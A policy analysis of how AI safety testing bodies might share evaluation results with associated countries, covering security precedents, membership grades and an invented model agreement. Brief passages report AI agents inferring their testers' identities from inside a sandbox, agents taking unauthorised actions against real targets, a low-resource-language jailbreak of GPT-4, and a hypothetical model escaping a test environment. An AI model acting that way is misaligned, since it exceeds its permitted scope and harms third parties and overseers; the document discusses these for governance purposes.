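The agreement that the UK and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 closely matches Thurnherr's suggestion that institutes share sensitive material with individual allies. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, the risks they pose and how to test them. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

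Sensitive reports will go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to it, so the others, including France and Japan, would need a different route to the same material. New Zealand is outside the Network but already has access to these channels. Access to sensitive results may therefore depend less on membership of an AI safety body than on whether a government already exchanges secrets with the host. An associate that does not would need its own security agreement, as Horizon Europe's associates do for classified research.

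### One result, sorted by who could see it

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. The testers had not planted a way into this one, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

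OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using the released version could therefore not expect the same success against a real company.

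UK AISI has already published the first three items in the table. The table sorts the other items using the Canadian institute's distinction between the public, trusted bodies, and developers.

| Part of the result | Who could receive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Everyone, once the model is out | It gives an attacker no method |
| Time and cost | Everyone, once the model is out | Defenders need to know how cheap attacks may become |
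| Task design in outline | Everyone | Readers need it to judge the score |
| Task design in full | Institutes that will run the test | A developer could train a model on it |
| Transcripts | The developer, and vetted specialists under supervision | They record the attack step by step |
| Any new flaws found in real software | The software's makers first, everyone after a fix | Others could exploit them in the meantime |

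Even the pass rate needs explanation, since 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. The Canadian institute recommends reporting such a range for almost every evaluation, because readers may otherwise assume that a small difference between two models is real.

Although two models have already beaten the range, its full design is still worth protecting. UK AISI expects to test other companies' models, and a model trained on the design would get a score that meant little. The Canadian institute notes that withholding a few questions is not enough to prevent this, because a developer can generate many similar questions from the public ones.

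Transcripts are the hardest part to share. They would show defenders which protections slowed the model down, but attackers could use the same information. They may also reveal details about the institute. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent confined to an isolated test environment had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators, and a timeline of some of its research. Someone would have to check many hours of logs for such details before a transcript could be shared.

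An associated country might gain earlier access to test results. According to Constantin, UK AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before the institute published its results, so a country with a right to the results at launch would have had them that much earlier than everyone else. This would be useful to a national cyber agency, but the early results might have been less reliable. If UK AISI found the setup error only while checking its results, an early report would not have mentioned it.

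### Sharing a result without handing over the data

The simplest method is to share a summary in a common format. The Canadian institute wants every evaluator to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. CAISI, the American institute, has published a template for such reports, and signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised a standard format for their public findings. A body could use the same headings for everyone and fill in more for its associates, so associates could see what they were not getting.

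Writing a safe summary may become harder as models improve. If agents can reconstruct more from the same description, the body will have to leave more out. In October 2026, UK AISI tested whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information.

Associates can also send staff to see results where they are held. The UK and US agreed in 2024 to let experts move between their institutes. A visiting specialist can see how the hosts reached a result and ask about it, without any files leaving the building. But visitors still take home what they remember. A small associate may also have only two or three people with the right skills, and find it hard to spare them for a year.

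A secure reading room requires less of both sides. The associate's officials visit for a day, leave their phones outside, and read the full report without making copies. Members of the European Parliament read drafts of a proposed EU–US trade agreement this way in the 2010s. It works for a 50-page report, but much less well for thousands of pages of transcripts, which specialists need to search with software. The host could provide the software on its own computers. UK AISI's open-source tool Transect, for example, helps evaluators follow what an agent did and find the parts worth reading closely.

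An associate could also send the host a test to run. The host would check the code, run it on the model and return the score, without giving the associate access to the model. The Network's third joint exercise worked similarly. Singapore ran the tests, including Kenya's tasks, and the other participants analysed the results in their own languages. This would suit a government that wanted to know, for example, whether a model's safeguards hold in Swahili.

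The associate would have to trust the host to run the test properly and report the score accurately. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer might also see the questions. The host would have to pay for computing power and staff, so it would probably limit the number of requests. The host would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Urgent warnings need the least detail. They have to cover what the danger is, who should act and how soon, but not how an attack works. In response to the Zero Energy results, the British cyber agency, the NCSC, told organisations to reassess their defences immediately in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The Five Eyes had warned in June that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more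 than defenders* (2026).

Both warnings were public, so countries outside these groups received them too. Martin reports that in the months after June, software makers issued fixes at record rates and nobody observed a comparable rise in attacks. The warning may have helped, but AI tools that find flaws faster could also explain the number of fixes.

### Originator control and what it costs

Intelligence services generally depend on originator control, which means that a recipient needs the originator's consent before passing information on. The EU and the UK apply this rule to each other's classified documents. If an AI safety body adopted it, and UK AISI sent the body a report using model details that OpenAI had given it in confidence, the body would need UK AISI's consent to share the report with an associated country. UK AISI might in turn need OpenAI's consent.

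The rule makes governments and companies willing to share information they would otherwise keep to themselves. A developer has less reason to object to a body with 20 associates if the developer must agree before any of them can see its information.

The main drawback is that reports drawing on several sources become difficult to pass on. If a report contains material from four suppliers, and each would independently agree to release it nine times out of ten, the associate receives it only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Even when everyone agrees, collecting the answers takes time, and a warning about a new model may be out of date within weeks.

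The rule also limits what a recipient can do with the results. A ministry that learns of a threat to power stations may not be allowed to tell the companies that run them. The country's parliament and auditors may be unable to see the warning, so they cannot check whether the ministry responded properly. An associate also cannot know what the suppliers have refused to release, which makes it hard to judge whether the agreement is worth the money.

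Intelligence services reduce these problems by writing some reports in two parts. The part below the "tearline" leaves out the sensitive details, and the supplier clears it in advance for wider release. Evaluators could do the same when they write up a test, which would be much quicker than asking for permission later.

### The need for warnings and the risk of losing developers

Countries outside the body need its warnings most, because they have the fewest other sources. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, UK AISI's findings inform its daily work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. A government with no institute and no close security relationship with the UK has to wait for publication. Yet its people use the same models, and attackers anywhere can use those models against its hospitals and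 banks, which may have weaker defences than British ones.

The argument for caution is that developers cooperate voluntarily and could stop if their information spread too widely. Thurnherr adds that an institute may not know enough to ask for missing information. If testing stopped, the associated countries would lose too, because their right to see test results would be of no use.

There is little evidence about how likely developers are to withdraw because an institute shared a result with a partner government, and no developer is publicly known to have done so. Anthropic did pause some external cyber evaluations in 2026 over a different problem, after agents in UK AISI's tests took unauthorised actions against real targets. A serious leak from an associated country might well prompt a similar pause, and the developer might not distinguish between the country that leaked and the other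 associates.

Developers mostly want to protect trade secrets and unreleased products, while outsiders mainly need to know what has become possible and what to do about it. OpenAI itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, so what UK AISI said about the danger revealed little that the company was trying to hide. For released models, the argument for warning everyone is therefore much stronger than the argument against.

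Protecting a company's confidential information conflicts with warning other countries when an institute finds something dangerous in an unreleased model. Outsiders face less immediate danger while few people can use the model, but a few weeks' notice would be most useful to them at that stage. The body could warn associates of the ability and the likely timing without naming the company, though some would guess correctly because there are so few frontier developers.

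Developers might accept this if they could check the text for errors and trade secrets but not block it. Anthropic has already agreed to similar terms with METR. It can make narrow redactions to METR's risk assessments but cannot veto them.

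## What would an association agreement with an AI safety body say?

An association agreement with an AI safety body would probably resemble a Horizon Europe association agreement, with rules on secrecy in place of most of the rules on grants. The associated country would get training, summaries of test results, urgent warnings and a seat in most meetings. The body could not promise access to unreleased models, because developers and their home governments would still control that. Nobody appears to have written such an agreement. Two think tanks have proposed grades of membership for AI bodies, and the other clauses have to come from precedent.

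### Proposals for grades of membership

Shortly before the Network first met in November 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed three grades of membership for it. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wanted to admit more countries without slowing the technical work or sending sensitive material to governments with weak cybersecurity. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed two grades of membership for a European laboratory that would build its own models.

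| Proposed grade | Who qualifies | Vote | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: core member | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Yes | All shared resources |
| Network: associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | No | Working groups and some shared resources |
| Network: observer | Other governments, international bodies, universities, companies | No | Particular projects |
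| CERN for AI: full member | Trusted allies that meet the stricter criteria | Yes | Models that need high security |
| CERN for AI: partial member | Other countries that meet basic criteria | No | Products run in the cloud and non-sensitive research |

Adan and colleagues also suggested a small secretariat, with permanent places for the UK and the US and rotating places for others. Members would pay voluntarily at first and perhaps by a formula later. The Network has not adopted these grades, but one of the suggestions would be easy to try. A new country could join a single project with a fixed end date, and existing members could see how it handled information before offering it anything lasting.

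The same authors advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network. They thought the information too sensitive even for some core members, and expected companies and the British and American institutes to prefer their own arrangements. The Network also could not make companies comply. In their view, companies cooperated with the UK and US partly because they were based there and those governments could put pressure on them. Such pressure can also work against an institute, as it did in 2026 when the White House asked two companies to keep models from the British one.

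Petropoulos and colleagues want the UK, Switzerland and Canada among the founders of their laboratory, alongside countries in the EU and the European Economic Area. All three have strong AI research centres and could help with the cost. The think tank puts that cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Each country that applied later would have an existing member as its main contact. Important decisions, including those on expansion, could require a large majority of all full members and a separate large majority of the founders. Under that rule, a country that missed the founding would always have less say than the founders, which is a good reason for an outsider to press for a place at the start.

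They recommend setting up the AI laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a separate legal entity that the EU can create for research with public and private partners. They think an organisation founded by treaty, like CERN, would take too long to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, was running 10 months after the Commission proposed it. The UK takes part in EuroHPC through its association with EU research programmes. If the AI laboratory worked the same way, a non-EU founder's place would probably depend on its own association with those programmes. Switzerland has lost its association twice.

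Some Swiss researchers fear exclusion from any such project. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* quotes a European Commission spokeswoman who wrote in 2025 that "normally this initiative is aimed at EU countries" and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI research institute in Lugano, expected politics rather than science to decide the matter. According to the Swiss government, Switzerland has since rejoined Horizon Europe as an associate and become an associate of the Digital Europe programme. This reduces the risk, but the EU still closes some AI competitions to associates that have not passed its assessment.

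A later plan looks more open. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, France, Germany and the Commission intended to launch a non-profit laboratory for frontier models in early 2026 with "European and international partners". But partners have no fixed rights until those rights are set out in writing.

### The parties, the legal form and who qualifies

The rest of this section sets out an invented model agreement. Every clause is inferred from a precedent or a proposal, and no government has negotiated any of it. The host is a testing body with about a dozen member states and the power to sign treaties. Many clauses adapt the *Agreement on the Participation of the Swiss Confederation in Union Programmes*, which Switzerland and the EU signed in 2025.

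**Parties and form.** The body and the associated state would sign a short agreement with no end date, like those of CERN's associates. Separate protocols, which a joint committee could revise, would hold the details that go out of date quickly, such as which tests the associate may join. The Swiss agreement also uses protocols this way, but it cannot enter into force until both sides have approved 13 other texts, on subjects such as air transport and farm trade. The model agreement would not depend on any other treaty. Member governments might object that this deprives them of leverage in other negotiations, and the EU's treatment of Switzerland suggests that they would value that leverage.

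The agreement would bind neither the developers nor their home governments. An annex would therefore list the developers that had agreed to let the body share results for their models, and on what terms. The memoranda that set out each institute's contribution to a CERN experiment are a rough precedent. A country could read the annex before deciding whether to pay. If only one or two developers had signed up, the country would know that its money would mainly buy results for models with downloadable weights.

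**Eligibility.** Western-led AI bodies mostly admit countries that share their values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded 15 AI governance instruments and institutions and found that those with a values test also concentrate on rights and safety. China proposed WAICO as a body that any sovereign state could join. Neither approach suits a testing body very well, because a democracy can still be careless with secrets and open membership would alarm developers.

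The model agreement would require a country to be able to protect information and act on it. The country would need to sign a security agreement with the body, name an agency to receive warnings, and adopt the body's testing standards. The OECD offers a precedent for this last condition. By 2024, nine non-members, including Brazil and Ukraine, had adopted its recommendation on AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

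*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists six criteria for assessing a country's participation in international AI governance. They would work badly as an entry test because two of them, belonging to a specialist AI safety or governance mechanism and taking part in joint evaluations, are the main things an applicant would hope to gain.

The security conditions would keep out some poorer countries, which often have the fewest other sources of warning. The clause on urgent warnings would therefore also apply to countries that don't meet those conditions.

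### What the associate contributes and what say it gets

**Contribution.** As at CERN, an associate would pay a tenth of a full member's share or a fixed minimum, whichever was higher. It could provide up to 60% of this as seconded staff or computing power, at prices agreed in advance. The partnership that runs clinical trials in Africa similarly accepts staff time. Contributions in kind would help governments that have skilled people but little money, and a testing body may need people more than money. But they would be harder to value, and a government could offer staff the body did not want, so the body would need the right to refuse them.

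The body would reduce an associate's contribution if it withheld test results, much as the EU does when it closes competitions to an associate, but the reduction would depend on the number of tests rather than the amount of money involved. If the body ran 20 tests in a year and withheld the results of six from an associate, it would credit the associate with 30% of its contribution. However, this method counts every test equally, and a refund would do little to make up for missing the most important result.

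**Seats and votes.** Associates could attend and speak at all meetings except closed ones, and the body would record their opinions before it voted. This follows CERN's practice more than Horizon Europe's. Associates could also propose tests and join working groups on standards. Similarly, six countries that were neither members nor observers of the Council of Europe, including Australia and Uruguay, took part in drafting its AI convention.

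Members may speak less frankly when associates are present, and would probably hold the most important discussions in closed sessions. Associates would then be paying to attend only the less important meetings.

### What the associate sees and may pass on

**Classes of information.** The body would sort its findings into four classes: public, open to all associates, open to security-cleared readers under supervision, and closed to associates. It could assign the classes based on how much harm each kind of access might do. To do this, it could adapt the Access–Risk Matrix that RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, developed for outside evaluators with the help of 39 experts.

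Officials tend to choose a stricter classification when in doubt, since they are unlikely to be blamed for keeping too much secret. Each restriction would therefore lapse after 90 days unless the body renewed it. Developers might dislike the deadline, because a busy official could forget to renew a restriction that was still necessary.

**Security vetting.** Anyone who read material in the supervised class would need clearance from their own government, as under the EU's security-of-information agreements. The body could also inspect the offices where an associate kept its results, much as EU auditors can inspect grant recipients in associated countries. Without inspections, the body would have to rely on each government's assurance that the results were secure.

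Many security services would refuse to let foreign inspectors in, especially if members did not accept the same inspections. Applying the inspection clause to everyone would be fairer, but it might put off the members with the most to share.

**Onward sharing.** The agreement would adopt originator control, meaning an associate would need the supplier's consent to pass on sensitive information. Each sensitive report would have a tearline marking off the part already cleared for sharing, which an associate's ministry could send straight to hospitals or power companies. To share anything else, the ministry would ask the supplier, which would have ten working days to reply. If it did not reply, the joint committee would take up the request. Treating silence as consent would be quicker, but developers would be unlikely to accept it, because a missed email could then expose a trade secret.

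**Urgent warnings.** The body would send urgent warnings to every associate, even those behind on payments or in a dispute, and to other states if the danger was immediate. The best precedent comes from public health. The Council of the EU notes that the EU and Switzerland cooperated more on cross-border health threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. Partway through the pandemic, the EU shut Swiss researchers out of many Horizon Europe competitions.

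Free warnings might discourage countries from paying for association. Associates would still have some advantages, such as questioning the testers and reading the evidence behind a warning. If these were not enough to attract countries, the body should accept having fewer associates rather than withhold a warning from a country under attack.

### Disputes, suspension and exit

**Disputes.** A joint committee with a co-chair from each side would meet once a year and whenever either side asked. The Swiss agreement has such a committee, and either side can ask it to discuss existing or planned limits on access to sensitive research. If the committee failed to settle a dispute over money, suspension or exit, either side could go to arbitration, as Cyprus and CERN can.

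Arbitrators could not overturn a decision to keep a result secret, because the members would never agree to give them that power. Associates could fairly complain that this excludes from arbitration the dispute they are most likely to have. As a partial remedy, both sides could appoint a security-cleared reviewer who would read the result and report only whether the restriction was reasonable.

**Partial suspension.** The Swiss agreement has a short list of reasons for suspension, mainly non-payment and a serious failure to let people move and work freely for the projects. If Switzerland does not pay, the EU sends a reminder, waits 20 working days and then gives notice of suspension, which takes effect after another 15 days. Existing grants continue, and access returns as soon as the EU receives the money. Human rights and foreign policy are not on the list, whereas Israel's association depends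 on a broader treaty that covers both.

The model agreement would allow suspension only for leaks, misuse of results, refusal of an inspection and non-payment. After a leak, 20 working days would be far too long to wait, so the body could cut off the supervised class the same day and would have 30 days to justify it. Training, urgent warnings and tests of models with downloadable weights would continue. Petropoulos and colleagues propose similar steps for their laboratory, from suspending a member's vote to expelling a member that passes on technology without permission.

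A short list would protect associates from unrelated disputes, but members would want to be able to act if an associate invaded its neighbour. Members could still end the agreement by giving notice, so the list would delay a political break but not prevent it.

**Exit and data.** Either side could leave with six months' notice, as under the Swiss agreement. The associate would pay its full contribution for its last year, and tests under way would continue if the developers agreed. The associate would return or destroy its restricted files within 30 days and keep protecting what it had learned. The EU's security agreements impose the same lasting duty, and the Swiss agreement allows audits to continue after termination.

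Nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of the body's reports, and once it has left the agreement, the threat of losing access no longer deters it from leaking them. The best protection would be to let associates read the most sensitive reports only on the body's premises, so that they would have little to return if they withdrew.

### How the agreement would work for one country

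Suppose Carrow, an invented country with no AI safety institute, signs the agreement. The body costs €150 million a year, and Carrow's GDP is 2% of the members' combined GDP, so it would owe €3 million as a full member. As an associate it would owe a tenth of that, €300,000, but the assumed minimum is €500,000, so Carrow pays the minimum. Under Horizon Europe's formula, it would pay €3.12 million, including the 4% fee.

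| Carrow's first year | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two evaluators on loan to the body | €240,000 |
| Computing power | €60,000 |
| Cash | €200,000 |
| **Total contribution** | **€500,000** |
| Four cleared specialists at home | €480,000 |
| A secure room and its equipment | €150,000 |
| **Total cost to Carrow** | **€1,130,000** |

Carrow would therefore spend more on using the results than on its contribution. A government that budgeted only for the contribution would receive reports that nobody in the country was qualified or allowed to read.

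Next, suppose a developer in another country lets the body test a new closed model three weeks before release. Along with its other tests, the body runs a set of questions that Carrow's specialists have already given it in their own language.

| Time | What Carrow sees | Whose agreement the body needs |
|---|---|---|
| During the tests | Nothing about the model | Developer and home government, for the tests |
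| A week before release | A warning, only if the testers find a serious danger, that does not name the model | Developer in advance, through the annex; home government must not object |
| Release day | Scores, costs, method and settings, including the results of Carrow's questions | Developer in advance, through the annex |
| The following week | The full report, which two cleared specialists read at the body's offices | Developer, for each report |
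| Two weeks after release | The public report, at the same time as everyone else | Developer, for any confidential details |

Carrow's main gain is getting the summary two weeks before the rest of the world. Its cyber agency could use that time to decide which public services to protect first.

Everything before release depends on the consent of the developer's home government, which could refuse in several ways. If it only barred the body from sharing anything with associates before release, Carrow would lose a week's warning but still receive the summary on release day.

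A government could also insist on testing the model first. The US executive order of June 2026 sets a classified threshold for the models it covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, so the body could not know in advance which models it would have to wait for. If the developer released its model as soon as a 30-day review ended, the body would have to start by testing the public version, with its safeguards on. Even the lightest tests would take a week or two, so Carrow's summary would arrive up to two weeks late. By then, Carrow would normally be reading the public report.

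The worst case is an order like the one in June 2026, which barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models. Carrow's evaluators and most of the body's staff would lose access to the model. They could still test models with downloadable weights, which would give Carrow a rough idea of what attackers might soon be able to do, but not of what the newest model could do.

The agreement could not force a government to consent, but it could require the body to tell Carrow by release day that it had withheld results and on whose instructions. If a home government's refusals affected six of the year's 20 tests, Carrow would get a €150,000 credit and owe only €50,000 in cash the next year. The members might object that they would be compensating Carrow for another government's decision, but the credit would give the body more reason to argue with that government.

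Carrow's best protection would be an annex that includes several developers, because a refusal may affect only one of them. In June, while Anthropic could not serve foreign users, OpenAI expanded its partnerships with organisations in seven countries and the EU, as Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile, so Carrow should not assume that either a refusal or consent would last.

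### Which body could offer it

Three kinds of host could offer such an agreement. The comparison below is an inference from how similar bodies have worked.

| | New treaty body | EU body | National institute with bilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The body, if its founders allow it | The EU | The institute's government |
| Time to set up | Probably years | About 10 months for EuroHPC | Probably months |
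| Access to unreleased closed models | None at first | Legal powers, mostly after release | Good, but voluntary |
| Associates' say | Whatever the treaty gives them | Observers who leave before votes | Whatever the host allows |
| Main danger | Nothing to share for years | Disputes between the EU and the associate | Disputes between the host and the developers' home government |

**A new treaty body** would in principle suit the model agreement best, because its founders could write associate status into its constitution. WAICO's history suggests how long this could take. China announced it in July 2025, and its founding agreement was ready for signature a year later. By 10 November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members, but only China had approved the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). In June, Guey and colleagues had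 found that WAICO had still not defined who would pay and who would decide. Unlike WAICO, which works on cooperation and development, a new testing body would also have to recruit specialists and win developers' trust.

**An EU body** would have the most experience of association. The AI Office can demand access to models on the European market, but it is part of the Commission and has no separate membership for a country to join. A Joint Undertaking could admit Carrow, but its purpose would be research, so it would probably not have the AI Office's powers.

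Recruitment could be another problem. Petropoulos and colleagues note that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 after struggling to hire, and that earlier Joint Undertakings restricted jobs by nationality. If an AI body had similar restrictions, Carrow could not send its two evaluators. Carrow's association could also lapse at the end of each EU budget period, as Switzerland's research association did.

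**A national institute** could start taking associates soonest, and the UK's is the obvious candidate. The UK already has arrangements on AI with several other governments, and its institute still tests unreleased models. Adan and colleagues also thought access to such models should remain bilateral. But associates would have no shared council and little influence over the host.

They would also depend on the host's relations with other governments, as the White House request of September 2026 showed.

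For Carrow, the national institute is probably the best place to start, since it already has results to share. But 20 associates could end up with 20 different sets of secrecy rules, and a report that drew on material from several of them would be slow to clear. The UK could avoid this by offering every country the same text and a single joint committee. If governments later founded a treaty body, they could transfer those agreements to it without negotiating again. Until then, if the UK lost access to a developer's models, all 20 associates would lose their early results from that developer too.

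## How much influence would associated countries have, and could rival powers be among them?

An associated country's influence over an AI safety body would depend mostly on whether it had something the members needed, such as skilled testers, money, or a language they do not speak. Norway and the associates of the International Energy Agency (IEA) have limited influence over some decisions they cannot vote on. A country with no testers of its own would have little say at first, and would join mainly for training and warnings.

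China could hardly become an associate on the same terms as Canada, because other governments would then hold back their sensitive results. It could still exchange testing standards and incident warnings with its rivals. In September 2026 it agreed with the US to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Norway and rules made without its vote

Norwegians rejected EU membership in referendums in 1972 and 1994. Norway instead belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which gives it access to the EU's single market. In return, it adopts the EU laws that govern that market but has no vote on them. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have also promised poorer EU countries about €3.3 billion for 2021 to 2028, nearly all of it from Norway.

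Under the EEA agreement, the European Commission must consult Norwegian experts when it drafts a law for the single market, as it consults those of the member states. Once the EU has passed the law, a joint committee decides how to add it to the EEA agreement. Norway can refuse, but the EEA agreement then provides for suspending the part of the agreement that the law affects.

Norway has never carried out a refusal to adopt an EU rule. One government announced in 2011 that it would reject a directive opening letter delivery to competition, but its successor dropped the objection two years later. In January 2025 the Centre Party left Norway's governing coalition because it would not accept three EU energy directives. An official Norwegian review concluded in 2012 that having to follow EU rules without a vote was the most troubling feature of the arrangement. Successive governments have kept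 the agreement anyway, evidently because they value access to the EU market more than a vote on its rules.

Associates of an AI safety body would start in a better position than Norway. They would adopt the body's testing methods and secrecy rules, but their own parliaments would still write their AI laws. If those laws required every model to pass the body's tests, associates would move closer to Norway's position, because a committee in which they had no vote could affect which products their companies could sell. Governments often write technical standards into law after the standards are set, so an associate should be careful about promising to do so in advance.

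Norway's right to be consulted early is the one most worth copying, because a draft is easier to change than a finished text. Its right to refuse is less valuable, since Norway could lose part of its access to the market by using it. An AI safety body could make refusal less risky by letting an associate opt out of one testing standard and keep everything else.

### The International Energy Agency's associates

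Oil-importing industrial countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. Members must hold emergency stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports and belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The OECD requirement kept out China and India, even after both had become among the world's largest oil consumers.

In 2015 the agency therefore began an association scheme with China, Indonesia and Thailand. India joined in 2017, and there were 13 associates by the end of 2023. Associates sign a legally non-binding declaration and have no duty to hold oil stocks. They exchange data, receive training and attend some meetings, but do not vote or help decide when members release emergency stocks. By the IEA's count, members and associates together use about 80% of the world's energy, whereas members alone used about 40% before the scheme began.

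Association with the International Energy Agency (IEA) mostly gives countries free access to the agency's work, with little say in its decisions. Still, the IEA needs Chinese and Indian data to forecast oil demand, so it has a reason to listen to both countries. Small associates don't have this leverage.

India evidently wanted more than association, because it asked for full IEA membership in 2023. Only OECD countries can join the IEA, and India is not one, so the IEA's members would have to change their founding agreement to admit it. An AI safety body could avoid this problem by basing membership on what a country can do rather than on whether it belongs to another organisation.

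The IEA's light declaration would suit the parts of an AI body's work that involve no secrets, such as training and common standards. It would be too weak to protect unpublished test results, which need binding secrecy rules.

### Where a country without a vote gets its influence

Lacking a vote would matter less to associates if the institution rarely held votes. CERN's Council tries to get close to unanimity, so an associate that speaks early may persuade a member to raise the associate's objection. Associates would be at a disadvantage when their interests conflicted with those of members, such as over which countries' languages to test first.

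An associate could also gain influence by becoming hard to replace, because members would have to take its threats to leave seriously. The Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, describes how Vietnam is using its manufacturing strength to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. An associate of an AI safety body might be similarly hard to replace if it had a team unusually good at testing in several West African languages, or if it hosted large data centres and could offer computing power.

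A country that brought nothing the members lacked would mostly be paying for access to the institution's work. That access might still be worth the price, but the country's government should not tell voters that it had gained a say in the institution's decisions.

### What a country with little testing capacity would gain

Training is the easiest benefit to provide, and countries already want it. In April 2026, UK AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters reported that Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said many countries now wanted to learn from the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain has often helped other governments set up similar institutes.

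Staff exchanges would teach more, but the country sending people could lose them. Even UK AISI pays less than private companies. A specialist from Nairobi or Dhaka who spent a year there would become attractive to employers offering several times a government salary, and might not go home. Shorter visits by more people would reduce that risk, although each visitor would see less of any one test.

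Poorer countries can contribute most, and gain most, by testing models in local languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful answers to under 1% of the requests in English, but to 79% when an attacker could try each of several such languages. Developers have had three years to fix this, and newer models may do much better, but checking requires someone who knows the language.

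At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Britain, the US and others announced a $100 million fund for African countries, partly to bring 46 African languages into AI models, according to Quartz. Britain's then foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that a discussion among only Europe, North America and China would "miss stuff". Adding a language to a model does not make the model safe in that language, and a model that works better in Swahili can also give better dangerous advice in it. An associate that wrote the tests for its own languages, as Kenya did for part of the Network's third exercise, would supply something the richest institutes cannot easily produce.

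### Whether grades of membership would fix a two-class order

Critics of tiers have a strong precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, and it asked all others to forgo such weapons. Because the cutoff was a date, no other country could ever qualify by meeting a standard. India refused to sign, and Jaswant Singh, later its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

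An AI safety body could create something similar without intending to. If its founders kept special voting rights and only they had well-staffed institutes, countries that started behind would find it hard to catch up. They might also resent a body that asked them to follow its standards and keep its secrets.

Defenders of association reply that the alternative is no access at all. This is partly right, because even training and a summary on release day would be better than waiting for publication. But the governments offering associate status also decide who may be a member, so they cannot treat exclusion as a given and need a reason for each restriction. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a transcript but a poor one for denying associates a vote on the training budget.

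CERN lets associates become full members, so their lower status need not be permanent. An AI body could do the same, and it could also let associates vote on matters that mainly concern them, such as training and the choice of languages. There would still be two classes of membership.

### The case for keeping the group small

If the body admitted a country that some members regarded as a rival, originator control would let the US or the UK refuse to send that country a particular report. But it would not protect what members said in shared meetings or stored in shared databases, so they would share less in both, and the other associates would also receive less information.

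Suspicion of China would be especially strong. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so Western officials would assume anything they sent to a Chinese institute would reach China's security services. The White House asked developers to keep new models even from British testers, and it would surely object to sharing test results with Chinese testers. Developers would probably object too, because they compete with Chinese companies.

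A small group can also act faster. The Cabinet Office says the renewed partnership between the UK and Canada covers technical standards and society's resilience to AI as well as evaluations. Two governments that already exchange secrets can agree on such things in a few meetings, but agreement among twenty governments with different laws might take years.

### The case for including China

Without China's participation, an AI safety body could not expect to influence how some of the most capable models are built. British and American testers can examine downloadable Chinese models such as Kimi K3, but they have no access to models that Chinese companies do not release. If one of those models escaped from a test environment and attacked foreign networks, the countries affected would have had no warning.

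Britain accepted this argument in 2023 when it invited China to Bletchley Park. The British Foreign Policy Group (2023), a think tank, called the inclusion of all the relevant parties the summit's singular success, and noted that the government had insisted on it despite reported objections from other countries and unease in Parliament. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged the foreign secretary to discuss frontier AI with Beijing during a visit in October 2024, because it was one of the few areas where the two countries could work together.

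Countries have found it easier to share science than test results. About 100 experts wrote the first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel had representatives from 30 countries, including China, the US and the UK, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The panel could include rivals because the report reviewed published research, so nobody had to reveal an unreleased model to take part.

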